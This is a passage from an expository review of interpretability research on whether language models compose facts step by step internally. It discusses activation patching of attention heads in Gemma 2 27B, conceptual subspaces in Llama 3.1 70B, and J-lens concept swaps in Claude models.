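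They also followed single facts from MQuAKE, the dataset that Liu and colleagues used. One-token answers first appeared at around layer 20 in Llama 3 8B, so it would be surprising if the same model reached a four-hop answer at layer 4. The methods do differ, since the tuned lens shows the word the model is about to produce and Patchscopes can detect a much weaker trace. But one would expect a guess based on association to leave a weak trace.

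Shortcuts could produce such a trace too, and Liu and colleagues screened for them only partly. Their three groups exclude questions that a model answers correctly without being able to recall all the facts, but not questions where it can recall every fact and still answers by association. Unlike Biran and colleagues, they did not test shortened prompts to see whether a model could answer without the full chain. In the *Pinocchio* example, a model could be able to recall every fact and still answer "Rome" because the book is Italian and the answer must be a capital.

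Keeping only the questions a model answered correctly makes this worse. Llama 3 answered about 33% of the four-hop questions in the three groups correctly, and GPT-J about 6%. The questions that remain may disproportionately be those where an early guess happens to be right.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, separated two-hop questions that a model answers through a shortcut from those it answers by reasoning through an intermediate concept. They classed a question as a shortcut if the model could still answer it after they masked part of it. They classed a question as reasoning only if no shortcut worked and the model named the right intermediate concept when it wrote out its steps. For LLaMA 2 7B, they found 1,878 shortcut questions and 328 reasoning questions.

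For each group, they took the 1,000 top-scoring tokens under the logit lens at the subject and measured how many appeared in Wikipedia text about the answer or the intermediate concept. Answer-related tokens made up 38% in reasoning cases and 35% in shortcuts, while tokens related to the intermediate concept made up 58% in reasoning cases and 5% in shortcuts. Answer-related information is therefore about equally readable at the subject whichever route the model takes, so finding it early is weak evidence of how the model reached the answer.

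When the researchers blocked attention from the last position to the subject, the damage began at slightly shallower layers for shortcuts than for reasoning cases. Weakening the tokens related to the intermediate concept lowered the probability of the right answer in the reasoning cases. These results are what we would expect if the model produces some answers early by association and others only after the intermediate concept.

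Noise and guessing may not explain all of the inversion, though. Liu and colleagues found that when a model failed a question despite knowing every fact, items late in the chain were less readable in shallow layers, especially at the last position, than when it answered correctly. Accidental matches should be as common in failures as in successes, unless the questions that models answer correctly tend to have more common answers. Controlling for how often each name appears in random descriptions would help to separate the two explanations.

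### Several candidates at once

A model may also depart from a strict chain by carrying several possible intermediate concepts forward together. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) proposed this in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* for two-hop questions in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. In their example, a model asked for the first letter of a banana's colour might activate yellow strongly and brown and green more weakly, then turn them into y, b and g.

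They tested the idea on 6,547 questions about facts such as the capital or calling code of the country where a celebrity was born. At each layer, they used the logit lens to score 117 countries, then fitted a linear model to predict the final scores of all possible answers from the country scores. From about two thirds of the way through the layers, the country scores explained more than half of the variation in the final answer scores, on average across models and question types. For calling codes in Llama 2 13B, they explained 86% at layer 25 of 40. On average, the country scores at the middle layers predicted the final answers better than the answers' own scores at those layers did.

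The relation partly held for invented people. When Shalev and colleagues applied the models they had fitted on the real celebrities to 100 invented names, the country scores still explained more than 30% of the variation on average. A language model can't have stored a direct link from an invented person to a capital, so this is some evidence that shortcuts aren't the whole explanation. But a name can suggest a nationality, which could raise the scores of a country and its capital independently, as in the parallel addition that Chughtai and colleagues found for single facts. Shalev and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show causation.

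Processing many candidates in parallel within a stage is compatible with staging. In the data, the countries' scores rose after the middle layers, then fell as the answers' scores rose. The model seems to process several countries at once but still move from countries to answers in later layers.

Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, studied models trained to reason in hidden states instead of words. They found that these states can encode several possibilities, but that the models do not search through them systematically. With stronger supervision of the intermediate steps, the models took fewer shortcuts, but their hidden states could hold fewer alternatives. Ordinary language models are not trained this way, so the result is only a reason not to assume that they search systematically among candidates when recalling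 a fact.

### How much order remains

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models use more of their depth on longer chains, as would be expected if each hop needed its own deeper layer. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the computation at later layers and positions. From this they calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence. On MQuAKE questions, the score did not rise with the number of hops. Later steps in simple arithmetic did not move to deeper layers either, although later work on a production model did find an ordered calculation.

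This result doesn't depend on Patchscopes, so it is useful independent evidence against a strict correspondence between hops and layers. But the measure is coarse, with 20 questions for each number of hops, and the average could stay the same even if one narrow lookup happened a few layers deeper. A flat score also doesn't distinguish a model that composes facts at a fixed depth from one that mostly answers by association.

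With enough multi-hop training questions, transformers can learn to work through a chain in strict order. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on facts about invented people. They found that the models answered four-hop questions by looking up the intermediate concepts one after another at successively deeper layers. On the larger of the two datasets, this took about two million four-hop training questions, 100 times as many as they used for two hops. Ordinary text is unlikely to have that density of four-hop questions about one set of facts, so training on it may favor associations over such a long chain.

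Yao and colleagues also prove that answering a question with k hops requires at least k/(8pdH) layers, where p is the number of bits per number, d the vector size and H the number of heads. The theorem covers the worst choice of relations and assumes that attention doesn't depend on which person the question is about. For the smallest GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers, the bound requires a second layer only beyond about 1.2 million hops. The bound grows in proportion to the number of hops, but it doesn't require a separate layer for each hop in a four-hop chain.

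The evidence therefore rules out hop-by-hop order as a general rule, though some models follow it on some questions. It is still consistent with a looser order, in which shallow layers recall candidates and deeper layers select among them. Yang, Sun and colleagues found the same division in two-hop questions, where switching off MLPs mattered most in early layers and switching off attention mattered more in the middle ones. This looser order is a much weaker claim than the one the Oshawa example suggests. It requires only that the material for the answer be present before attention extracts it, so the model need not find Italy before Rome.

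## Exchanging attention-head outputs between prompts

To find out whether a model uses a country that can be decoded from its hidden state, researchers have to change the encoded country. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, Hong and colleagues did this for the Oshawa puzzle by exchanging the outputs of attention heads between prompts. They found two heads near the middle of Gemma 2 27B that often carried a country from one puzzle into another. In one experiment, the model's top answer became the capital of the transferred country in more than 40% of cases.

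### How activation patching works

Hong and colleagues used activation patching on single components, such as attention heads, at the last position of the prompt. They recorded a component's output on one prompt, which they call the alternative prompt, and substituted it into the model's run on another, the normal prompt. All later layers then computed with the replacement, and the researchers compared the scores for possible answers to the normal prompt with and without it.

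Researchers can also disturb a component with random noise or replace its output with an average. Hong and colleagues argue that such methods locate functions poorly because they also pick out low-level processing unrelated to the question. In an exchange, the replacement output is one the model itself produced on another prompt, and with well-chosen prompts only one piece of information changes.

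The meaning of the result depends on the prompts. Suppose both prompts are questions about the capital of the country containing a given city, and the city in the alternative prompt is Lausanne. If patching a head makes the model answer "Bern", the head could equally have carried Switzerland or Bern. The two prompts need different kinds of answer to distinguish these explanations.

### The puzzles and the expected answer

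Hong and colleagues collected at least ten cities, ten universities and ten landmarks for each of more than 40 countries. They asked ChatGPT for raw lists, then extended them by hand and cleaned them, such as by deleting city and region names that ChatGPT had attached to landmarks. Some university names, such as University of California, Berkeley, still include a city.

In each puzzle, the source is a city, university or landmark, and the answer is the capital or calling code of the country it is in, which makes six types of puzzle. As in the Oshawa prompt, the country never appears. Gemma 2 27B needs more examples for these puzzles than for one-step ones, but it reaches high accuracy with 20 examples.

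In one patching example, the normal prompt pairs cities with capitals ("Shanghai, Beijing. Busan, Seoul.") and ends with "Birmingham", so the answer is London. The alternative prompt pairs universities with country calling codes ("Nagoya University, 81.") and ends with "EPFL", a university in Lausanne, so the answer is 41.

If a head outputs the finished answer, patching it should push the model towards 41. If it outputs Switzerland in a general form, the rest of the model should combine Switzerland with the normal prompt's request for a capital and produce Bern. Hong and colleagues therefore look for Bern, the type-corrected answer, which combines the alternative prompt's country with the normal prompt's type and is not the correct answer to either prompt.

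They measure the effect with the gap between two logits, averaged over many pairs of prompts. For this pair, the gap is

Δ = logit(London) − logit(Bern)

If Δ₀ is the average gap without patching and Δ₁ the average gap with it, the normalised effect is

(Δ₀ − Δ₁) / Δ₀

Suppose London scores 20 and Bern 8, a gap of 12. If patching changes the scores to 17 and 14, the gap falls to 3 and the effect is 75%. An effect of 100% means the two answers tie, and a larger effect means Bern scores higher than London.

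The effect would also be 75% if London fell to 11 and Bern stayed at 8, even though the patch would only have weakened the original answer. Hong and colleagues therefore also recorded the type-corrected answer's rank among all possible outputs.

### Two heads that carry the country

Heads in Gemma 2 27B share some of their internal vectors, so Hong and colleagues patched them two at a time. This tended to produce stronger effects than patching single heads. Only a few pairs had large effects, and heads 30 and 31 in layer 24, written (24,30;31), had by far the largest.

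When they moved this pair's output from university-to-code prompts into city-to-capital prompts, the type-corrected capital reached the top ten in at least 73% of cases and first place in more than 40%. Without patching, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. They repeated the exchange with other combinations of source and answer, using at least 100 prompts each time. The table shows the experiments where the normal prompt asks for a capital and the paper reports a top-ten figure.

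| Output taken from | Inserted into | Layers of patched pairs | Type-corrected capital in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| University to code | City to capital | 24 | at least 73% |
| University to code | Landmark to capital | 24 | about 69% |
| City to code | Landmark to capital | 24 | about 66% |
| City to code | University to capital | 24 and 35 | about 64% |
| Landmark to code | University to capital | 24 and 35 | about 59% |

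In every row, the two prompts differ in both source type and answer type. Shortcuts therefore do not easily explain the results, since a direct association between EPFL and 41 would not favour Bern.

The exchange also worked in the other direction. When Hong and colleagues moved outputs from city-to-capital prompts into university-to-code prompts, the type-corrected code came first in around 60% of cases. Codes may be an easier target, though, because Gemma 2 writes numbers one digit at a time and many countries' codes start with the same digit. A match on the first digit alone would be weak evidence that the exchange worked.

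The last two rows of the table include a second pair, heads 22 and 23 in layer 35, written (35,22;23). Hong and colleagues found that this pair also carries the country, and they patched both pairs at once in most of the additional experiments.

Multiplying the exchanged outputs by a constant sometimes improved the results. The constants tested were 1, 1.5, 2 and 4, and the best value was typically around 2. At 4, the benefit often levelled off or reversed. For example, when outputs from university-to-capital prompts were moved into city-to-code prompts, the type-corrected answer ranked first in around 50% of cases at 2, but only slightly above 40% at 4. Doubling may help because other components still carry the original country, and a stronger signal can outweigh them. But the model would not normally produce a doubled output, so the unscaled results are better evidence of how it normally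 works.

Another possibility is that the university-to-code prompt already activates Bern alongside 41, and patching only carries Bern into the other prompt. Hong and colleagues tested this by measuring the model's confidence in answers of the wrong type, such as China's calling code when the prompt asks for the capital, and found that it was negligible. However, they measured only the final output, so the heads in layer 24 could still promote Bern, Zurich and 41 together, with later layers suppressing the answers that don't fit the question.

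### Is it the same representation each time?

Hong and colleagues also compared the outputs of the layer 24 pair using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They used 120 prompts whose final source was in Italy or Spain, ten for each combination of country, source type and answer type. The outputs were similar when the country matched and much less similar when it didn't, regardless of source type or answer type.

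This evidence is correlational, but together with the exchanges it supports the claim that the model forms the same representation of a country from different kinds of prompts. If the model had separate representations of Switzerland for universities and for cities, replacing one with the other should not produce Bern so often.

Neither result shows where the model derives the country. Hong and colleagues call these heads "bridge-resolving", but attention heads move information between positions, and all of these exchanges took place at the last position. An earlier layer may already have derived Canada at the word "Oshawa", and the heads in layer 24 may only copy it to the last position. Biran and colleagues found this kind of early lookup in other models. The result is consistent with the model having the country available by layer 24 of 46, about 52% of the way through the network, but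 the lookup could happen much earlier.

### Heads that carry the type of answer

To produce Bern, the model also needs the information that the answer should be a capital. To find components that carry this information, Hong and colleagues used pairs of prompts with identical sources but different types of answer. One prompt might match landmarks to capitals, and the other might match the same landmarks to calling codes.

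The heads with the strongest effects, which *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* calls output-concept heads, were mostly in deeper layers. The paper shows four pairs, one each in layers 36 and 45 and two in layer 41, between 78% and 98% of the way through the network. Their outputs depended mainly on the type of answer and hardly at all on the source or its country.

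As a control, Hong and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers within a prompt, for example pairing Nantes with Canberra and Sydney with Paris. Such a prompt still shows that a capital should come next, but no longer that it should be the capital of the source's country. The heads' outputs were very similar to those for normal prompts with the same type of answer, so the heads seem to signal that the answer is a capital without specifying which one.

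In 2023, Hendel, Geva and Globerson described task vectors, and Todd and colleagues described function vectors. Both are activation patterns that compactly represent how inputs relate to outputs in a prompt's examples, on simple tasks such as naming a country's capital or a word's antonym. Hong and colleagues extended this work to puzzles with an unstated step, where the country and the type of answer can vary separately.

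There is less causal evidence for the output-concept heads than for the heads that carry the country. Because of limited time and computing power, Hong and colleagues ran the exchange for only one combination, from landmark-to-code prompts into landmark-to-capital prompts. The remaining evidence, including the shuffled control, is based on cosine similarity. Similar outputs suggest what a head encodes, but they don't show how much the final answer depends on it.

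### What turns Canada into Ottawa?

The heads in layer 24 encode the country and the output-concept heads encode the type of answer, each largely independently of the other. On the sequential account, some component must use both to look up Ottawa, but Hong and colleagues do not identify one.

Hong and colleagues exchanged MLP outputs at the last position and found weaker effects than for attention heads. The MLPs with noticeable effects came after layer 24, and their outputs varied mainly with the type of answer. The researchers concluded that MLPs do little to supply the country, even though they are natural candidates because they can act as lookup tables.

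That doesn't rule out a second lookup by MLPs, because the experiment was unlikely to detect one. It moved outputs from university-to-code prompts into city-to-capital prompts. An MLP that looks up the final answer would have produced 41 for EPFL, so moving its output would not be expected to make Bern more likely. An exchange between two capital prompts about different countries would be a better test. If an MLP's output then carried Bern, while the outputs of the layer 24 heads carried Switzerland, the two steps would be much easier to distinguish.

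Without such a test, the results could also be explained by heads adding independent contributions in parallel. The heads in layer 24 might make every Swiss-related answer more likely, while the output-concept heads make every capital more likely. Moving the Swiss contribution into a puzzle that asks for a capital would then produce Bern without a second lookup.

The order of the layers doesn't settle whether the computation is staged. The main country pair is 12 layers shallower than the first of the four pictured pairs that carry the answer type, as one might expect with staging, but the second country pair, in layer 35, is only one layer shallower. More importantly, staging is a claim about the country and the specific answer, and a signal that means "a capital" doesn't specify Ottawa. Later edits to single concept directions in production models provide more direct evidence.

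### More examples, a smaller model and other facts

The number of examples in the prompt greatly affected whether the model used the country. With two examples, patching the layer 24 pair still left the type-corrected answer ranked roughly in the thousands in the weakest 30% of cases. With 20 examples, the answer reached the top ten in at least 73% of cases. Outputs for different countries also became less alike with more examples, and their cosine similarity fell towards 0.2.

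However, with only two examples, the outputs were already partly separated by country, even though exchanging the outputs had little effect. The model may derive the country from the source by default but use it only once the examples show that it matters.

*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar gap between representation and answer. It constructs concept vectors by adding up the outputs of attention heads in early to middle layers. These vectors can represent the right concept even when the model gives the wrong answer. They become less dependent on the form of the prompt as the number of examples grows.

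Hong and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model from the same family, with 20 examples. Its accuracy varied widely:

| Source | Capital | Calling code |
|---|---|---|
| City | 71.7% | 47.5% |
| University | 25.8% | 57.5% |
| Landmark | 66.7% | 23.3% |

Hong and colleagues moved head outputs from university-to-code prompts into city-to-capital prompts and again found a small set of heads with noticeable effects. The strongest pairs were in layers 15 and 22 of 26. But the effects were much weaker than in the larger model, and the outputs separated countries less clearly. They conjecture that larger models have more specialised components.

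Two models are not enough to establish that. The smaller model also failed more than 40% of the university-to-code puzzles. If it hadn't learned which country a university was in, patching could not have transferred the right one. This could explain part of the weaker effect, unless Hong and colleagues limited the exchange to puzzles that the model answered correctly. But the model answered nearly 72% of the city-to-capital puzzles correctly, so it may have relied more on other routes, such as shortcuts.

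Puzzles about 36 well-known companies tested whether the mechanism extends beyond geography. The source could be a product or a founder, and the answer could be a founder, a product or the headquarters city. For example, a puzzle could go from the iPhone to Cupertino through Apple. With 16 examples, Gemma 2 27B answered 73.5% of product-to-founder puzzles, 80.7% of product-to-headquarters puzzles and 88.6% of founder-to-headquarters puzzles.

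They then patched six pairs of heads at once, about 0.8% of all heads in the model, and again saw the type-corrected answer rise. In one experiment, they moved outputs from founder-to-product prompts into product-to-headquarters prompts, and in the other, from product-to-founder prompts into founder-to-headquarters prompts. The results were somewhat weaker than for geography, and single pairs separated companies less clearly than they had separated countries.

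The six pairs, in layers 22 to 35, included both country pairs from the geography puzzles, so these heads are not specific to countries. They may carry whatever intermediate concept the examples require, or they may move many associations of the source at once. The company puzzles don't distinguish between these possibilities.

Countries are especially favourable intermediate concepts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* reports that the best models composed facts internally about 80% of the time when the intermediate concept was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. The same heads may therefore not do as well on questions about dates. Hong and colleagues' puzzles were also all in English, and all the intermediate concepts in them have familiar names. Their work on numerical concepts used small transformers trained from scratch,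 so it doesn't extend the two-hop result to other production models.

The figures above come from the June 2025 version of the paper. Hong and colleagues presented a revised version at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The revised abstract keeps the claim of step-by-step composition but no longer mentions "highly localized structures" in the model.

### A conceptual subspace in a larger model

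Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from another model family in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*. They looked for a subspace, a limited set of directions within the hidden state, that a model builds from its examples and then uses to answer. Their main model was Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers.

Most of their experiments used a reverse-dictionary task. The prompt gives examples of descriptions paired with words, then ends with a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite" (answer "moon"). They drew on a database of 1,854 everyday objects. The model's accuracy rose from about 75% with one example to 88% with 24.

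Xu and colleagues first identified the directions along which hidden states varied most at each layer. These directions changed quickly from one layer to the next up to about layers 36 to 40, and were much more stable after that. Xu and colleagues then extracted the subspace the later layers shared.

To test whether the model uses this subspace, they damaged part of the prompt, ran the model, and restored only the subspace portion of the hidden state from an undamaged run. They then measured how much of the lost log-probability of the right word came back. With 24 examples, the results were as follows:

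- When they had damaged the descriptions in the examples, up to 91% came back, with the peak around layer 40.
- When they had damaged the words in the examples, up to 88% came back, also around layer 40.
- When they had damaged the final description, up to 98% came back around layer 42, and 82% still came back at layer 78.

Restoring a random subspace of the same size had much less effect. Deleting the conceptual subspace lowered the log-probability of the right word by more than 1 at the most sensitive layers (around 44 to 45 and 77 to 78), a loss of more than 63% of its probability if the logarithms are natural. Keeping only the conceptual subspace and deleting everything else left performance almost unchanged at most layers. Because deleting the conceptual subspace didn't make performance collapse, Xu and colleagues infer that the model has partly redundant routes to the answer.

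Xu and colleagues also patched individual attention heads. When they damaged the examples, the heads that mattered were in layers 17 to 40. The heads that mattered for the final description were mainly in layers 33 to 42, with a few in the last two layers. They conclude that early to middle layers construct the subspace and later layers use it to produce the answer. The effects were weaker in smaller models, as in the Gemma experiments.

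Layers 33 to 42 are 41% to 53% of the way through Llama 3.1 70B, close to the depth of the main country pair in Gemma 2 27B. The two studies agree less on when task information arrives. In Llama, the heads that matter for the examples lie in the first half of the network, while the output-concept heads in Gemma lie in the last quarter. A model might work out the task early and bring in the answer type again when choosing a word, but neither study tests this.

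The subspace result is also weaker evidence for sequential composition than the exchanges of countries. In the reverse dictionary, the concept and the answer are both "moon", so restoring the concept after damaging the description may amount to restoring the answer. The result supports a transition from an abstract representation to a word, but not from one concept to a different one. Xu and colleagues found comparable effects on four other single-step tasks. Two of these, landmark to country and country to capital, together form one of Hong and colleagues' puzzles, but Xu and colleagues tested them separately.

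## Replacing the intermediate concept inside production models

Hong and colleagues swapped the whole output of attention heads, which could have moved many associations of a country along with the country itself. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have made narrower edits by replacing single concepts inside the company's production models. They compared the layers where replacing the intermediate concept takes effect with the layers where replacing the answer does.

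### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the intermediate concept is Texas.

They traced the computation with an attribution graph, a diagram of how a model's internal features influence one another on a single prompt. A feature is a pattern of activity that often stands for one recognisable concept. Individual neurons are harder to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The method has four steps.

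1. Train a substitute for the model's MLPs that uses 30 million features, only a few of them active at a time.
2. Run the substitute on the prompt. It reuses the original model's attention patterns and adds a correction wherever its output differs from the original's.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the answer, and drop the weak links.
4. Group related features by hand.

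In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which favour saying some capital. The Texas and "say a capital" features together activate features for saying "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues report that the model also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't go through Texas.

The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers checked it by changing features in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

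To replace Texas, the researchers first ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Substituting other places also changed the answer, but places that aren't U.S. states needed a stronger intervention.

The shortcut can't explain the answer "Sacramento", since the prompt still said Dallas. Parallel addition can explain it without a second lookup, because California's associations and the push towards capitals would together favour Sacramento. The graph, in which two separate inputs meet at "Austin", fits parallel addition about as well as it fits the sequential account.

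The Dallas example is also one of the successes that Lindsey and colleagues chose to present. They say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They offer the examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, without claiming that they are typical.

### Deriving the J-lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The method assigns each vocabulary token a direction in the hidden state, which researchers can use to read or edit a concept. The paper applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key tests on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

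Suppose a researcher adds a small vector δ to the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t. The final hidden state at the same position, or at a later position t′, then changes by approximately

[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)] δ

The term in brackets is a Jacobian, a matrix that lists how fast each number in one vector changes with each number in another. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things: what a hidden state generally disposes the model to say, and what this particular prompt does with it. To isolate the general part, Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each, over all positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

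J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

To read a hidden state h, they replace all the remaining layers with this one matrix and then apply the model's own output step:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

W is the output matrix and norm is the final normalisation. The formula gives every token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens are those the hidden state tends to make the model say. If J(ℓ) leaves vectors unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

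Averaging over later positions matters because an intermediate concept is rarely the next word. When a model is about to output "8", its hidden state may encode the concept of a spider, and in many other texts such a state would lead to the word "spider" a little later.

Each row of W J(ℓ) is the J-lens vector of one token. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that, to a first approximation, this vector is the direction in which a small push raises the token's score fastest on average across contexts.

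### Turning a spider into an ant

One of the test prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Claude completes with "8". In the middle layers, the J-lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

To replace the spider with an ant, Gurnee and colleagues write the hidden state as

h = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + rest

where v₁ is the J-lens vector for "spider", v₂ is the one for "ant", and the rest is at right angles to both. They then exchange the amounts c₁ and c₂ and leave the rest alone. This is the same as setting

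h′ = h + (c₁ − c₂)(v₂ − v₁)

For example, if the hidden state contains 5 units of spider and 1 of ant, the swap removes 4 units of spider and adds 4 of ant. If it contains hardly any spider, the swap does almost nothing. Applying the swap at every position in the prompt changed the model's top answer from "8" to "6".

They repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, each time choosing the replacement at random from the same category. A swap counted as successful only if the answer implied by the replacement became the model's top output, which happened in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The early LLaMA-2 tests used a much looser standard, counting any movement towards the expected output.

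A failed swap is only weak evidence that Claude used a shortcut on that prompt, because the J-lens vector may instead have been a poor match for Claude's representation of the concept. The quality of the vectors clearly matters, since swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors worked substantially less often in all three models.

Swaps also work on intermediate steps that aren't facts, such as a planned rhyme. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 continues "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens shows "fight" at the start of the second line, before the model has written any of it. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

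### Testing the parallel-addition account

An outside researcher whom Anthropic invited to review the work considered parallel addition the main alternative explanation for the factual swaps. Take the capital of the country that makes champagne. Suppose the model's vector for France is the sum of a general French component f and a component for "country", and its vector for Paris is the sum of f and a component for "capital". China and Beijing have the same structure with a Chinese component g. Then

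China − France = g − f = Beijing − Paris

If swapping the countries and swapping the capitals pushed the hidden state in exactly the same direction, a successful France-to-China swap would show only that the model represents Frenchness, not whether it performs a second lookup. Gurnee and colleagues were similarly concerned that the vector for "spider" might already partly encode "8".

Both versions predict that the two swaps will work at about the same layers. The test applied each swap over different ranges of layers, using successful trials on Sonnet 4.5. The intermediate swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, or about four of the 25 evenly spaced layers sampled.

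In a range of layers, therefore, replacing the intermediate concept redirects the answer, while replacing the answer has much less effect. The sequential account predicts this result, but the simple form of parallel addition does not. The result is better evidence for staging than the average layers found with Patchscopes because it compares effects on the output for the same prompts, whereas the Patchscopes averages often covered different questions.

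The median doesn't show what happens on every prompt, though. The reviewer and two collaborators reproduced the J-lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model from Alibaba. On some of the prompts they examined, replacing the answer was about as effective as replacing the intermediate concept, so parallel addition could still explain those results. They built their lens from only 25 text samples, which could have obscured a real difference, although Gurnee and colleagues found that a J-lens built from just 10 samples outperformed the logit lens and the tuned lens on Sonnet 4.5.

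A second weakness is that the control relies on an accurate J-lens vector for the answer. If the vector for "Paris" matched the model's representation of Paris poorly in the middle layers, swapping it there would fail even if the model had already computed the answer.

### Three numbers in order

An arithmetic experiment avoids that weakness because it includes a test that doesn't use the J-lens. Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49 to the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which has intermediate values of 21 and then 42.

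In the J-lens readings, all three numbers are absent for roughly the first third of the network and then rise together for a while. They separate at around 71% of the depth, where 21 first ranks top at the last position. The number 42 does so about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers.

Gurnee and colleagues then used activation patching to check whether these depths matter for the answer. For the first step, they averaged hidden states over many prompts where the step's result was 21, and separately over many where it was some other number. They added the difference between the two averages to the hidden state at a single layer and checked whether the output moved towards the answer that the other number implies.

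- Replacing 21 changed the answer at around 71% of the depth, and had no effect much earlier or later.
- Replacing 42 changed it at around 79%.
- Replacing 49 changed it only in the last few layers.

Changing the 21 has less effect at later layers because the model has already doubled it. The two methods agree on the depths, so the order is unlikely to be an artifact of the lens. With 25 sampled layers, however, eight percentage points of depth is only two samples, so the exact boundaries are uncertain.

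Csordás, Manning and Potts had found no such shift to deeper layers for later steps of simple arithmetic in Llama and Qwen models. Opus 4.5 may work differently, or their coarser measure may have missed a few narrow steps. The ordered result covers one form of expression in one model, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

The researchers also swapped concepts in Sonnet 4.5 on the same expression. There, the J-lens showed "doubled" as a single concept, which suggests that the model had merged "times" and "2" into one operation. Each of the following swaps made the implied answer the model's top prediction.

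| Concept replaced | Replacement | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 |
| 42 | 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 |
| doubled | tripled | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 |

The first two rows are hard to explain as a sum of associations. The replacement is 63 in both, but one swap leads to 133 and the other to 70. The later layers must have performed different operations on the number depending on which step it replaced.

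Swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer, so the first addition apparently happens in a part of the hidden state that J-lens vectors don't capture.

### Which part of the representation drives the answer

To find out how much of a concept's representation affects the answer, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of intermediate concepts without the J-lens. To represent China, for example, they averaged hidden states over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediate concepts.

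They split each of these vectors into two parts. The first is its closest approximation as a sum of 25 J-lens vectors with non-negative weights, and the second is the remainder. They call the set of hidden states that such short sums can express the J-space. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance. They then swapped each part separately on 90 two-hop prompts.

| What they swapped | Answer followed the swap |
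|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors of the two concept names | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 6% |

In the last row, they held the concept's J-space part at its original values throughout the run, so later layers couldn't write the new concept into it. Success fell from 28% to 6%, which suggests that the remainder usually affects the answer by changing the J-space part in later layers.

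So most of what distinguishes China from other concepts in a hidden state has little direct effect on these answers. A probe could accurately read China from that part and still mislead us about what the model uses to compute its answers. The result also helps address a possible circularity, since J-lens vectors are built to be good at changing what a model says. The vectors in this test came from ordinary averages, and the small part of them that overlaps with the J-space still caused most of the change in the answers.

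### One vector for several questions

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model uses one representation of a country to answer different questions. They used prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak", and made the same France-to-China swap inside the model for each. The model gave China's capital, language and continent. Because the prompts name France, the test shows how the model uses a concept but not how it infers one.

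The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 12 swaps per question. The expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the edit raised this to 101 trials.

Success varied widely around this average, depending on the type of concept. Swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials. Swaps between months worked some of the time and swaps between animals rarely did, while swaps between number words failed in all 48 trials at normal strength. Swaps tended to fail where the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly present in the hidden state. We would expect this from the swap formula, since the size of the edit depends on how much of the original concept there is to remove.

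Swaps of number words may fail because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or because it represents them in a form that the vectors for words like "three" don't match. Either way, the model could still have a shared representation, but the evidence for one is strongest for countries, which were also the most favourable intermediate concepts in earlier tests on other models.

### Removing the concepts altogether

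Gurnee and colleagues also deleted J-space content from Sonnet 4.5 by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position over a band of layers. They kept any vector whose token was among the unedited model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the model could still output its answer.

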